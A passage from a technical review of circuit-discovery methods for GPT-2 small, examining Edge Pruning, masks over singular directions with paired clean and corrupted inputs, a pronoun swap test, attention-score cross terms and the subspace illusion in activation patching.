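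Part of the difficulty follows from the gradient formula, although ACDC does not use gradients. Reversing a list depends heavily on position, and the positions are the same in the clean and corrupted lists. A part that depends only on position therefore has the same activation in both runs, so no method that swaps activations between them can detect it. Conmy and colleagues noticed this and randomised the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, in the corrupted run. The low scores were obtained after this change. Zeros may also suit compiled models unusually well, since these models have no unrelated circuits to disrupt. The test therefore does not show that zeros are the better choice for a trained language model, but Edge Pruning with corrupted prompts remains untested against a known circuit.

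### Several circuits for one task

If a model has redundant parts, different runs of the same method could find different circuits. In an appendix, Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on IOI, GT and GP from 12 random starting points each. Sparsity and faithfulness hardly varied, but the edges did. For most pairs of circuits, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two was between 0.5 and 0.7. If the two circuits are the same size, roughly a fifth to a third of each circuit's edges are missing from the other. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that some parts may be vital and others redundant, and leave open how to define a circuit in that case.

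Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits rather than relying on different starting points to produce them. After finding one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, they trained a second mask with an added penalty for every edge it shared with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1% by the same measure. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They also found a three-edge circuit for the task, and could still find another good circuit after excluding any one of those three edges. They conclude that a circuit found by such a method is one of many that can do the task and should not count as the model's only mechanism for it.

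Chen and colleagues' experiment differs from Edge Pruning in two ways that make low overlap easier to achieve. It sets removed edges to zero, so the circuits need not work alongside corrupted activations, and its accuracy measure considers only two names, whereas KL divergence compares predictions for the whole vocabulary. The model may contain many separate mechanisms for IOI, as Chen and colleagues believe. But the earlier control with shuffled networks suggests that a mask over some 32,000 edges may be flexible enough for the search to build a working circuit from parts that the model does not normally use together. Running the same search on shuffled weights, where there is no mechanism to find, would help distinguish these explanations.

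## Masks over singular directions with a joint clean and corrupted input

Edge Pruning can cut any connection between two parts of a model, but it treats each part as a whole. If an attention head does two things at once, a mask over nodes or edges cannot keep one and drop the other. Ahmad and colleagues therefore split each weight matrix into its singular directions, which act as independent channels, and trained a mask value for each one. In most of the matrices, this value sets how much clean and corrupted input passes through the channel. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had already shown in 2024 that attention heads communicate through specific directions of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues used these directions to look for separate functions within a single head or MLP.

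### Singular value decomposition

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each of which measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The input directions $u_k$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first. For an input x, written as a row of numbers, the output is

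$$xW = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

The number $x\cdot u_k$ is the projection of the input onto direction k. It depends on the prompt, while $\sigma_k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ depend only on the weights.

For example, a matrix might have two singular directions. The first has $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\sigma_1 = 10$ and $v_1 = (1, 0)$. The second has $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$, $\sigma_2 = 2$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. The input (1, 2) has projections of 2.2 onto $u_1$ and −0.4 onto $u_2$, so the output is (22, −0.8).

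### Folding in the biases

Most layers also add a bias, a constant vector that does not depend on the input, and SVD applies only to matrices. Ahmad and colleagues put a 1 in front of every input and add the bias to the matrix as an extra row. Multiplying the longer input by the taller matrix gives the same result as the original layer:

$$[1, x]\begin{pmatrix} b \\ W \end{pmatrix} = b + xW$$

An MLP needs two such matrices, one before its nonlinear function and one after. In an attention head, the query and key biases become an extra row and column of the QK matrix. The value bias goes into the OV matrix. This works because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so averaging over tokens leaves a constant unchanged. The output bias belongs to the whole attention layer, so each head gets an equal share of it.

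In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the extended QK matrix is 769 by 769. Only 64 of its singular values are nonzero, because a head's queries and keys have just 64 dimensions. The OV matrix has 65 nonzero singular values, since the output bias can add one. Ahmad and colleagues discard the directions with negligible singular values before training, which increases KL divergence by about 0.000001.

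If the MLP matrices have full rank, this leaves about 37,000 directions in the whole model, which is consistent with the two sparsity figures the paper reports for each task. For IOI, the mask removes 91.32% of the directions with nonzero singular values, or 98.66% if the discarded directions also count as removed. The second figure is less informative because more than 80% of the directions it includes had no effect even before masking.

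### Two halves of a matrix

Let M be a diagonal matrix of mask values $m_k$ between 0 and 1, and let I be the identity matrix. Any weight matrix then splits exactly into a masked part and its complement:

$$W = U\Sigma M V^{\top} + U\Sigma (I-M) V^{\top}$$

On its own, this split changes nothing, since the parts add up to the original. It becomes a test when the parts receive different inputs. Ahmad and colleagues stack the two parts on top of each other and place the clean and corrupted activations side by side as a joint input:

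$$y = [\,x,\;\tilde{x}\,]\begin{pmatrix} U\Sigma M V^{\top} \\ U\Sigma (I-M) V^{\top} \end{pmatrix}$$

Here x is the clean activation and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, each with its 1 already attached. Matrix multiplication pairs the first half of the input with the upper block and the second half with the lower block. The clean activation therefore passes only through the masked part, and the corrupted activation only through the complement. Written out by direction, the output is

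$$y = \sum_k \sigma_k\left[m_k\,(x\cdot u_k) + (1-m_k)\,(\tilde{x}\cdot u_k)\right]v_k$$

This formula mixes clean and corrupted values as Edge Pruning does, but applies the mixture to a single number inside a part instead of the part's whole output. If all the mask values in a matrix are equal, the formula mixes the matrix's complete clean and corrupted outputs, as a mask over nodes would. Unlike Edge Pruning, this mask cannot cut one connection and leave the others intact, because a direction's output is added to the residual stream, where it is available to every later part.

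Collecting the terms without a mask value gives a more useful form:

$$y = \tilde{y} + \sum_k m_k\,\sigma_k\,\big((x-\tilde{x})\cdot u_k\big)\,v_k$$

The first term, $\tilde{y} = \tilde{x}W$, is the matrix's output in the corrupted run. Each open direction adds the projected difference between the clean and corrupted inputs, multiplied by its mask value and singular value. The bias does not contribute to this difference, because both inputs begin with the same 1. It reaches the output through $\tilde{y}$, regardless of the mask.

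In the example above, let the corrupted input be (1.8, 1.4). Its projections are 2.2 and 0.6, so it agrees with the clean input along the first direction and differs along the second. The corrupted output is (22, 1.2), and the masked output is (22, 1.2 − 2$m_2$). The first direction produces most of the output, but its mask value does not appear in the masked output.

In general, if a direction has equal clean and corrupted projections, its mask does not affect the KL term, so the sparsity penalty removes the direction. The same happens in Edge Pruning to an edge whose clean and corrupted activations are equal.

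Ahmad and colleagues say the split keeps the inputs to later layers within their expected distribution. The split preserves the weights exactly, but the earlier objection to runs that mix clean and corrupted values still applies, even within a single head.

### Algorithm 1

The paper's Algorithm 1 trains all the masks together and leaves the model's own weights frozen:

1. For every head and MLP, build the matrices with the biases folded in, compute their SVD and attach a mask value to each direction.
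2. Run the original model on the corrupted prompt and store the inputs that its OV and MLP matrices receive. These stay fixed.
3. Run the masked model on the clean prompt. In each head, the masked QK matrix determines the attention weights, and these give a weighted average of the current activations. This average and its stored corrupted counterpart form the joint input to the split OV matrix.
4. In each MLP, use a joint input twice, once before the nonlinear function and once after it.
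5. Add all the outputs to the embeddings and compute the probabilities of the next token.
6. Compare these probabilities with the original model's on the clean prompt, compute the loss and adjust the mask values by gradient descent.

The QK matrix has only its masked part, because a corrupted complement would mix incompatible attention scores within one head.

As in Edge Pruning, the "clean" activations in step 3 come from the masked model as it runs. Whether the KL term favors keeping a direction therefore depends on the mask's values for the other directions.

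With all OV and MLP masks at 0, every layer writes exactly what it wrote in the corrupted run, whatever values the attention masks take. The algorithm doesn't mask the embeddings, but both prompts in the usual pairs end with the same token, so the prediction is still that of the corrupted run.

As given earlier, the loss is the KL divergence plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the mask values. Here λ is 0.00015.

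Each fully open direction adds a penalty of 0.00015, so it is worth keeping only if it lowers the KL divergence by more than that. With all 37,000 directions open, the penalty would be about 5.6. The mask for IOI keeps roughly 3,200 directions, with a penalty of at most 0.48 and a KL divergence of 0.21.

Ahmad and colleagues don't sample mask values from a hard-concrete distribution, as Edge Pruning does. Their L1 penalty pushes every positive mask value toward 0 with equal strength, so it can bring the values for unsupported directions very close to 0, but it doesn't force the others to 0 or 1. They mention an Edge Pruning-style penalty on the number of open directions as future work.

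Training takes little data or compute. IOI and GP each have 1,000 training prompts, GT has 2,000, and all experiments ran on a single A40 GPU. The corrupted prompts follow Bhaskar and colleagues' datasets, with additional examples for GT and GP.

### Two directions in the gendered pronoun task

The GP task has the clearest example of what this loss selects. Ahmad and colleagues measured the average projection of several OV directions on prompts with masculine names ("he" prompts) and prompts with feminine names ("she" prompts). They also multiplied each output direction $v_k$ by the model's output matrix to see which words it favours. They call these fixed word preferences "logit receptors".

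The table shows five of these directions, labelled by layer, head and rank, all counted from 0, so L11.H7.SV0 is the top singular direction of head 7 in layer 11. The two columns of changes, calculated from the published averages, show how much zeroing or swapping changes what each direction writes to the residual stream on an average "he" prompt. Zeroing removes the singular value times the projection, whereas swapping replaces the projection with its average on "she" prompts.

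| Direction | Favoured words | Singular value | Mean on "he" prompts | Mean on "she" prompts | Change if zeroed | Change if swapped | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11.H7.SV0 | herself, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 0.000013 |
| L9.H7.SV1 | his, he | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV0 | her, she | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV1 | her, she | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.82 |
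| L6.H3.SV30 | they, them | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

Zeroing L11.H7.SV0 has about 16 times the effect of zeroing L9.H7.SV1, but swapping L9.H7.SV1 has 12 times the effect of swapping L11.H7.SV0. The learned masks rank the two directions in the same order as swapping does. L11.H7.SV0 writes nearly the same thing for both genders, so it cannot help the model choose between them. An analyst looking at the weights alone might easily mistake it for the model's "she" signal, because it has the largest singular value in the table and favours feminine words.

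L9.H7.SV1 mainly pushes masculine words down when the name is feminine, which also differs from what its favoured words suggest. Its projection is strongly negative on "she" prompts and close to 0 on "he" prompts.

A direction with a mask value of 0 still writes its corrupted value. For L11.H7.SV0, this value is about as large as the clean one, so the full model and the circuit get the same constant push towards "herself". Ahmad and colleagues say this direction encodes variance without a discriminative signal, but its projection hardly varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The direction is an obvious candidate for explaining why the model gives "herself" a high score in general, but the mask would hide it.

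The size of the swap does not fully explain the masks. L6.H3.SV30 changes by only 0.38 in a swap, slightly less than the 0.42 of L11.H7.SV0, but its mask is 1. One likely reason is that it changes more consistently. The gap between its two averages is more than three times the standard deviation on either kind of prompt, whereas for L11.H7.SV0 the gap and the standard deviation are about equal. In many pairs of prompts, the difference in L11.H7.SV0 will therefore have the opposite sign from its average difference, and its contributions to the gradient will tend to cancel. Depth probably matters too, because five more layers can process the output of a head in layer 6, but only the last MLP comes after a head in layer 11.

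### What a mask value of 0.53 means

Mask values don't have to be 0 or 1, so some end up in between. In an OV or MLP matrix, a value of 0.53 gives the direction 53% of its clean projection plus 47% of its corrupted one. For L9.H7.SV1 on an average "he" prompt paired with a "she" prompt, the mixed projection would be −0.15. MLP input matrices feed a nonlinear function, so a mask value of 0.5 in those matrices need not have half the effect on the MLP's output.

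In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat every replacement of an activation as a dose, where +1 is the clean value, −1 is the corrupted value and 0 is the midpoint. On this scale, a mask value m corresponds to a dose of 2m − 1, so a mask value of 0.53 is a dose of 0.06, close to the midpoint.

Zero ablation also has a dose, which depends on the pair. If we use the averages from the table as a "he" and "she" pair, zeroing L9.H7.SV1 on a "he" prompt is a dose of 0.6, between the clean and corrupted values. Zeroing L11.H7.SV0 is a dose of about 80, because its clean and corrupted values are so close together that 0 is 40 times as far from their midpoint as they are from each other.

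The same paper gives some evidence that intermediate mask values behave predictably. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it measures how much later directions contribute to the model's verdict on whether a statement is true when one or two earlier neurons that carry much of that verdict are changed. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted these contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 (mask values of 0.75 and 0.25) with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Within the natural range, half a change upstream therefore had roughly half the effect downstream, at least on this task.

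Ahmad and colleagues report a mask value of 0.53 for a QK direction in head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one of the heads that copy the correct name in IOI. QK matrices have no corrupted complement, so the mask only scales the direction's term in the attention score to 53% of its normal size. This direction gives the first token of the prompt a much higher score than all later tokens. Two other QK directions in this head have mask values of 0.64 and 0.97.

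If training has converged, a mask value can settle between 0 and 1 only where the benefit of raising it slightly equals the penalty of 0.00015 per unit. All directions with intermediate values then have the same marginal benefit, whether the value is 0.53 or 0.97. Where an intermediate value settles depends on how quickly the benefit flattens out as the value rises. The loss therefore does not quite support Ahmad and colleagues' interpretation of higher values as stronger contributions.

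In the sparsity figures, a direction counts as kept if its mask value is above 0.01, so one at 0.02 counts the same as one at 1. The paper doesn't describe a rounding step like the one in Edge Pruning, and it is unclear how well its circuits would work if every mask value were set to 0 or 1.

### Results on the three tasks

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
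|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.32% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| GT | 95.21% | 0.23 | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |
| GP | 96.81% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make the same prediction. The GP circuit is the best of the three. It keeps about 1,200 directions, loses two points of accuracy and has an exact match of 86%.

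On IOI, the circuit loses nine points of accuracy, although it keeps the most directions. The full model's accuracy is 0.79, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. They only compared the two names, whereas the 0.79 was presumably measured by requiring the right name to be the most likely word overall.

The GT result is the weakest, since the circuit and the model disagree on two thirds of the prompts. Exact match is a poor measure here because so many end years are correct, but the paper has no better one. Hanna and colleagues' probability score would have shown whether the circuit can still do the task.

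For IOI, the KL divergence is close to the 0.20 to 0.25 that Edge Pruning reached with about 1,100 edges. This comparison is only weak evidence of which method finds the smaller circuit, because directions and edges are different units. A circuit of 3,200 directions also includes every connection between them.

Ahmad and colleagues state that their directions reach a substantially lower KL divergence than either randomly chosen directions or those with the largest singular values (top-k). They refer to Appendix B for the numbers, but it doesn't contain them. The claim about top-k is plausible, because the mask excludes L11.H7.SV0, whose singular value is more than twice that of any other listed direction. But one example isn't enough to show how much training the mask helps. The paper also doesn't report the KL divergence of the fully corrupted run.

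### Inside heads from earlier circuits

On IOI, the masks broadly agree with the circuit found by hand. The heads that copy names, their backups and the "negative" heads have higher average QK mask values than other types of head, and heads outside the circuit have values near 0. Most heads in the circuit keep only a few of their directions.

Ahmad and colleagues then interpreted single directions by looking at which tokens score highly on them. In head 9.6, the QK direction with a mask value of 0.64 separates names from verbs. Names and other entities score 3.52 on average, while actions such as "went" and "gave" average −4.44. The direction with a mask value of 0.97 responds to names, usually more strongly at the first mention than at the second. In head 9.9, another head that copies names, one direction scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower on average than the first, which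 would help the model avoid the repeated name.

Other interpretations have weaker support. One direction in head 10.0 ranks the right name above the repeated one in 54% to 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Ahmad and colleagues say this closely mirrors the model's own success rate on IOI, but that rate is 79% in their results table.

In GT, a plausible attention pattern doesn't guarantee a high mask value. A head in this task has to find the year that sets the lower bound. One QK direction in head 9.1 gives the relevant year token its highest score on 90.9% of prompts but has a mask of 0.00003, while another does so on only 72.7% and has a mask of 1. Equal clean and corrupted values cannot explain the near-zero mask, because a closed QK mask deletes the direction's term altogether. The direction is probably redundant, since several directions in the head favour the same token and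 some can be removed with little effect on the loss.

### The swap test

A trained mask shows that a set of directions suffices to imitate the model. To test whether the gender directions control the pronoun, Ahmad and colleagues intervened on them in the unmasked model. They used 150 "he" prompts and 156 "she" prompts and proceeded as follows:

1. Compute each gender direction's average projection on both kinds of prompt.
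2. For each prompt, take the difference between the other gender's average and the current projection.
3. Multiply it by the singular value and the output direction, and in some runs also by an amplification factor of up to 20.
4. Add the result to the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer, and compute the new prediction.

The table shows the logit of the correct pronoun minus the logit of the opposite pronoun. A flip is a correct prediction that changes to the opposite pronoun.

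| Amplification | Logit difference, "he" prompts | Flips from "he" | Logit difference, "she" prompts | Flips from "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | +2.53 | – | +2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The paper's claim that the interventions flip pronouns "with perfect accuracy" depends on the amplified runs. Swapping in the other gender's natural values turned most "he" predictions into "she" but hardly any "she" predictions into "he". The published rates fit 66 flips out of 79 and 5 out of 106, so they leave out about 40% of the 306 prompts, on which the model's first choice was not the correct pronoun before the intervention.

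The difference between 83.5% and 4.7% is suspicious, because the two swaps are mirror images and should shift the logits by about the same amount. They do for amplification above 1. Going from 1 to 2 lowers the logit difference by 2.72 on "he" prompts and 2.74 on "she" prompts. But going from no swap to 1 lowers it by 3.63 and 1.83, respectively. Both differ from 2.7 by about 0.9 in favour of "she". The same 0.9 appears when only the masculine or only the feminine directions are swapped.

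Something in the procedure apparently shifts the output towards "she" by the same amount at every swap strength. The paper does not discuss this. A possible source is the last step, which recomputes the logits from the edited residual stream. A small mismatch with the model's own computation would have this effect. Without the shift, an unamplified swap would leave both kinds of prompt close to a tie, at about −0.2 for "he" and +0.1 for "she", and the flip rates would probably be much closer together than the published ones.

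This makes the test more informative than its flip rates suggest. The raw logit difference, "he" minus "she", differs by 2.53 + 2.84 = 5.37 logits between the two kinds of prompt. An unamplified swap accounts for about 2.7 of these, or half. The directions in this small set thus carry about half of the model's preference through what they write directly, and the other half remains to be explained.

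The amplified runs add little to this. A vector that favours "she" will make the model output "she" if it is large enough, whether or not the model normally uses it to choose the pronoun. On the dose scale of *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the natural range ends at −1, which is a full swap. An amplification of 2 is −3, and an amplification of 20 is −39. In that paper's experiments, the response levelled off beyond −1. In the pronoun test too, each additional unit of amplification has less effect at the upper end, about 1.6 logits between 15 and 20. The final normalisation of the residual stream is a likely reason.

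### From matching outputs to mediation

The swap test edits only the final residual stream, so no later layer can change its output in response, and the test measures only what the directions contribute directly to the logits. The paper does not test whether the directions also pass information to other heads, as a direction in layer 6 presumably must. The mask training lets later layers respond, but it rewards only a match in the final output. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish each direction's causal role, and suggest adding activation patching.

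*Every Ablation Is a Dose* shows what such a test can look like. It swapped activations during the run, let the rest of the model respond, and measured the total effect on the answer. Swapping one or two neurons removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's preference for the right verdict. However, the paper chose its candidates by the words each direction favours and trained no mask to find them. The results show that single directions can have large effects in models much bigger than GPT-2 small, but not that a mask over singular directions would find them there. All of Ahmad and colleagues' masks are for GPT-2 small and short prompts built from templates.

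### Fixed axes

The mask can open or close singular directions but cannot rotate them. Suppose the model represents gender along a line halfway between two input directions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. A change in gender then shifts the projections onto $u_1$ and $u_2$ equally, so the mask has to keep both directions, along with anything else they carry. If several matrices split the relevant feature this way, the circuit will be larger than the computation it describes.

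Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match the features a model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) partly justify this expectation in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a small artificial model with known features, in which a head had to attend to a token pair when the first token had one feature and the second had another. After training, the top singular directions of the QK matrix matched these two features. They also proved that the match in this case is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

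Features in real models are less evenly spread. When Franco and colleagues made the artificial features nearly as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions was still above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

The true features of language models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether features match singular directions. If they do, a few directions should account for most of a head's attention to a token. On an IOI prompt in Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, one to four directions were typically enough in the heads they examined. When they randomly rotated the directions, this concentration disappeared. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, which is further evidence against choosing directions by the size of their singular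 values.

This work covers only the QK matrix, and its theory does not extend to the OV and MLP matrices, where the joint input operates. For MLPs, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* reports that singular directions in the GPT-2 family can be interpreted as pairs of a detected input pattern and a written output, and it finds the important ones without training a mask. These directions still come from the weights. *Beyond Patching* instead derives its directions from task gradients across paraphrased prompts, on the grounds that such directions do not generally line up with a model's individual units.

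## Attention scores, where similar clean and corrupted features can mislead a mask

Ahmad and colleagues give OV and MLP matrices a joint clean and corrupted input, but QK matrices only the clean one. Closing a QK mask therefore deletes the direction instead of giving it its corrupted value. They feared that when the corrupted prompt produces about the same attention scores as the clean one, a paired mask would remove directions the head uses. This risk is real, but it also exists for the matrices they did pair. There is also the opposite risk that a direction appears to carry the task only because someone patched it.

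### Two sets of scores in one softmax

An OV or MLP matrix acts on one vector at a time. A QK matrix compares two, the activation $x_i$ of the token that is looking (the query) and the activation $x_j$ of the token it might attend to (the key). Leaving out biases and a constant scaling factor, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k)$$

A softmax then turns all the scores for one query into weights that sum to 1. If the matrix were split into a masked part and a corrupted complement, as the OV matrix is, the score would become

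$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\left[m_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k) + (1-m_k)\,(\tilde{x}_i\cdot u_k)(\tilde{x}_j\cdot v_k)\right]$$

Ahmad and colleagues object that this puts two measures of similarity into one head. The softmax makes each token's attention depend on the scores of all the tokens, so the corrupted scores could distort the clean pattern. For example, if the open directions raise Mary's score by 2 points relative to John's, and the corrupted values of the closed directions do the reverse, the head attends equally to both names, which it may not do in either run.

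Deleting directions has a similar problem. With every QK mask at 0, all scores are 0 and the head attends equally to all available tokens. Paired masks at 0 would at least reproduce the corrupted run's attention pattern. Neither method guarantees a natural attention pattern when only some directions are open.

### Clean, cross and corrupted terms

The other objection concerns training. Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed score proportional to

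$$m\,x_i W\tilde{x}_j + (1-m)\,\tilde{x}_i W\tilde{x}_j$$

where W is the QK matrix. If the two products are nearly equal, they argue, training will push m towards 0 even if the direction is useful. The formula is odd because it contains no product of a clean query and a clean key. It describes a mixed query compared with a fully corrupted key, which is not what splitting the matrix would produce.

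The general case mixes both sides. For one direction, let a and b be the clean projections of the query and the key, and ã and b̃ the corrupted ones. With the same mask value on both sides, the product is

$$\big(ma+(1-m)\tilde{a}\big)\big(mb+(1-m)\tilde{b}\big) = m^2ab + m(1-m)(a\tilde{b}+\tilde{a}b) + (1-m)^2\tilde{a}\tilde{b}$$

The first term is the clean score and the last is the corrupted one. The cross terms in the middle compare a token from one prompt with a token from the other. At m = 0.5, the cross terms together have half the total weight.

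Cross terms can make a mask's result depend on where training starts. Suppose a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both −1 in the corrupted run. Their product is 1 in either run, but at mask value m it is (2m − 1)², which falls to 0 at m = 1/2. If the head depends on this score, gradient descent will tend to keep the direction when m starts near 1 and leave it out when m starts near 0. Splitting the matrix creates no cross terms, so the score would be 1 at every mask value and the sparsity penalty would always remove the direction.

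### An invented example of false removal

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two names. One singular direction adds 4.0 to the correct name's score in the clean run and 3.9 in the corrupted run. It adds nothing to the other name's score, and no other direction affects either score. For simplicity, let the model's probability for each name equal the head's attention to it.

| Mask value | Score, paired | Right name | KL divergence | Score, zeroed | Right name | KL divergence |
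|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 0 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 0 | 3.9 | 98.0% | 0.00009 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.60 |

Ahmad and colleagues' penalty is 0.00015 for a fully open direction. Closing the paired mask increases the KL divergence by only 0.00009, so the loss is lower with the mask closed than fully open. The best mask value is about 0.18, because opening the mask that far reduces the KL divergence by more than it adds to the penalty. With a corrupted score of 3.95, the best value would be 0. If closing the mask deletes the direction, the best value is above 0.99. The paired mask therefore nearly removes the direction, even though the head has no other means of finding the right name.

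The scores do not have to be similar across the two runs for this to happen, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same run. If the direction added 9.0 to the right name and 5.1 to the other in the corrupted run, the right name's lead would still be 3.9.

### The same blindness in OV and MLP masks

Ahmad and colleagues report no experiment that tests the exception. One could train a paired and an unpaired QK mask on the same prompts, then delete from the full model the directions on which the masks disagree and measure the damage.

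Ahmad and colleagues' argument about similar scores also applies to OV and MLP matrices, where a mask has no effect on a direction with equal clean and corrupted projections. They treat removing one such OV direction, L11.H7.SV0, as a success because the direction does not distinguish "he" from "she", but they would call removing a shared direction from a QK matrix a mistake.

Each judgement is reasonable under a different criterion. A shared direction does not explain why the model produced one answer rather than the other, but it may be necessary for producing either. By pairing some matrices and not others, the method applies one criterion to the OV and MLP matrices and another to the QK matrices, then combines the results in one circuit.

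Much of what a head attends to is the same in both prompts, which is a practical reason to treat attention differently. In IOI, a head has to attend to the names whether the answer is Mary or John. The functions that Ahmad and colleagues found in head 9.6, such as separating names from verbs, are useful in both prompts. A paired mask would probably have removed much of this shared function, so their account of the head may depend on treating attention as an exception.

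Deletion avoids the error caused by similar prompts but not the one caused by backups, so it can still remove directions that look useful, as it did in head 9.1 on GT. In head 6.9, two QK directions each score the relevant year highest on 83.3% of prompts, but their masks are only 0.000007 and 0.15, probably because a stronger direction picks out the year on every prompt.

### Cross terms in Edge Pruning

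Edge Pruning mixes clean and corrupted activations before they reach the QK matrix, with separate masks for query and key edges. The head still computes a single set of scores, so there is no second similarity map, but there are cross terms. For a query edge with mask value p and a key edge with mask value r, the product is

$$pr\,ab + p(1-r)\,a\tilde{b} + (1-p)r\,\tilde{a}b + (1-p)(1-r)\,\tilde{a}\tilde{b}$$

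Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 does not remove the cross terms. If p is 1 and r is 0, the head compares a clean query with a corrupted key. This comparison can show whether the clean query alone is enough to restore the right attention.

Similar clean and corrupted activations can also cause a mask to leave out the edges that form a head's keys. In the IOI pair where "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to", both names are first mentioned before the change. Because a token in GPT-2 can only receive information from itself and earlier tokens, the activations at those first mentions are identical in both runs. A head that attends to them gets the same keys whether its key edges carry clean or corrupted activations, so the sparsity penalty can remove those edges without changing the circuit's output. The circuit diagram would then show what determines the head's query, but not what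 the query matches.

Bhaskar and colleagues still reached a KL divergence of about 0.2 on IOI, so cross terms evidently don't prevent a masked model from approximating the full model's outputs. This weakens the case for leaving QK matrices unpaired, although it doesn't show that the mask found the right query and key edges. One could also pair singular directions this way, by mixing the clean and corrupted values of each direction's query and key projections before multiplying the projections. This would avoid the second similarity map, but the mask would still miss features shared by the clean and corrupted inputs, because it uses corrupted values as the replacement.

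### Why a start-of-sequence direction might survive

The top QK direction in head 9.6 has a mask value of 0.53 and gives the first token a score 20 to 25 times larger than those of later tokens. Ahmad and colleagues found similar directions in other heads and tasks. The mask was trained to find what matters for choosing a name, so it seems strange that it would keep a direction that responds to the beginning of a text.

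A plausible explanation is that the mask deletes a direction that detects the start of a prompt. If both prompts begin with the same word, the first token has identical activations in the two runs, because it cannot receive information from later tokens. Only the query can differ, and this direction probably responds similarly to most queries. Keeping it would then make little difference under a paired mask, but deleting it would move attention from the first token to other words and change the head's output.

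Ahmad and colleagues did not test this inference. It would explain why the direction survives, but not why the value is exactly 0.53. Perhaps about half of the normal score is enough to keep most of the attention on the first token.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite error. They patch only one direction within an activation. With a unit vector v and the projections $p_A$ and $p_B$ of two prompts' activations onto it, patching from A into B gives

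$$\mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Patching along a direction v can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along v and the rest of the model responds to v. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. A disconnected direction differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later parts of the model. A dormant direction has the same value on both prompts, but later parts respond to it when it changes. If v is the sum of the two, the difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation, and that movement also changes the activation along the dormant direction.

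Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. Patching along the sum of the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if the third unit had been patched instead. Patching only the first or only the second unit would not change the output.

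Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. They used IOI pairs that differ in the order of the first two names, so the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier manual work had found that it contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this MLP's hidden activations with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer when patched. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations to zero. They split the direction into the part that affects the matrix's output and the part that doesn't.

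| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part it ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% means that the two names score equally on average. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output on its own eliminated about 70% of the direction's effect, as expected from the illusion.

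### The reply

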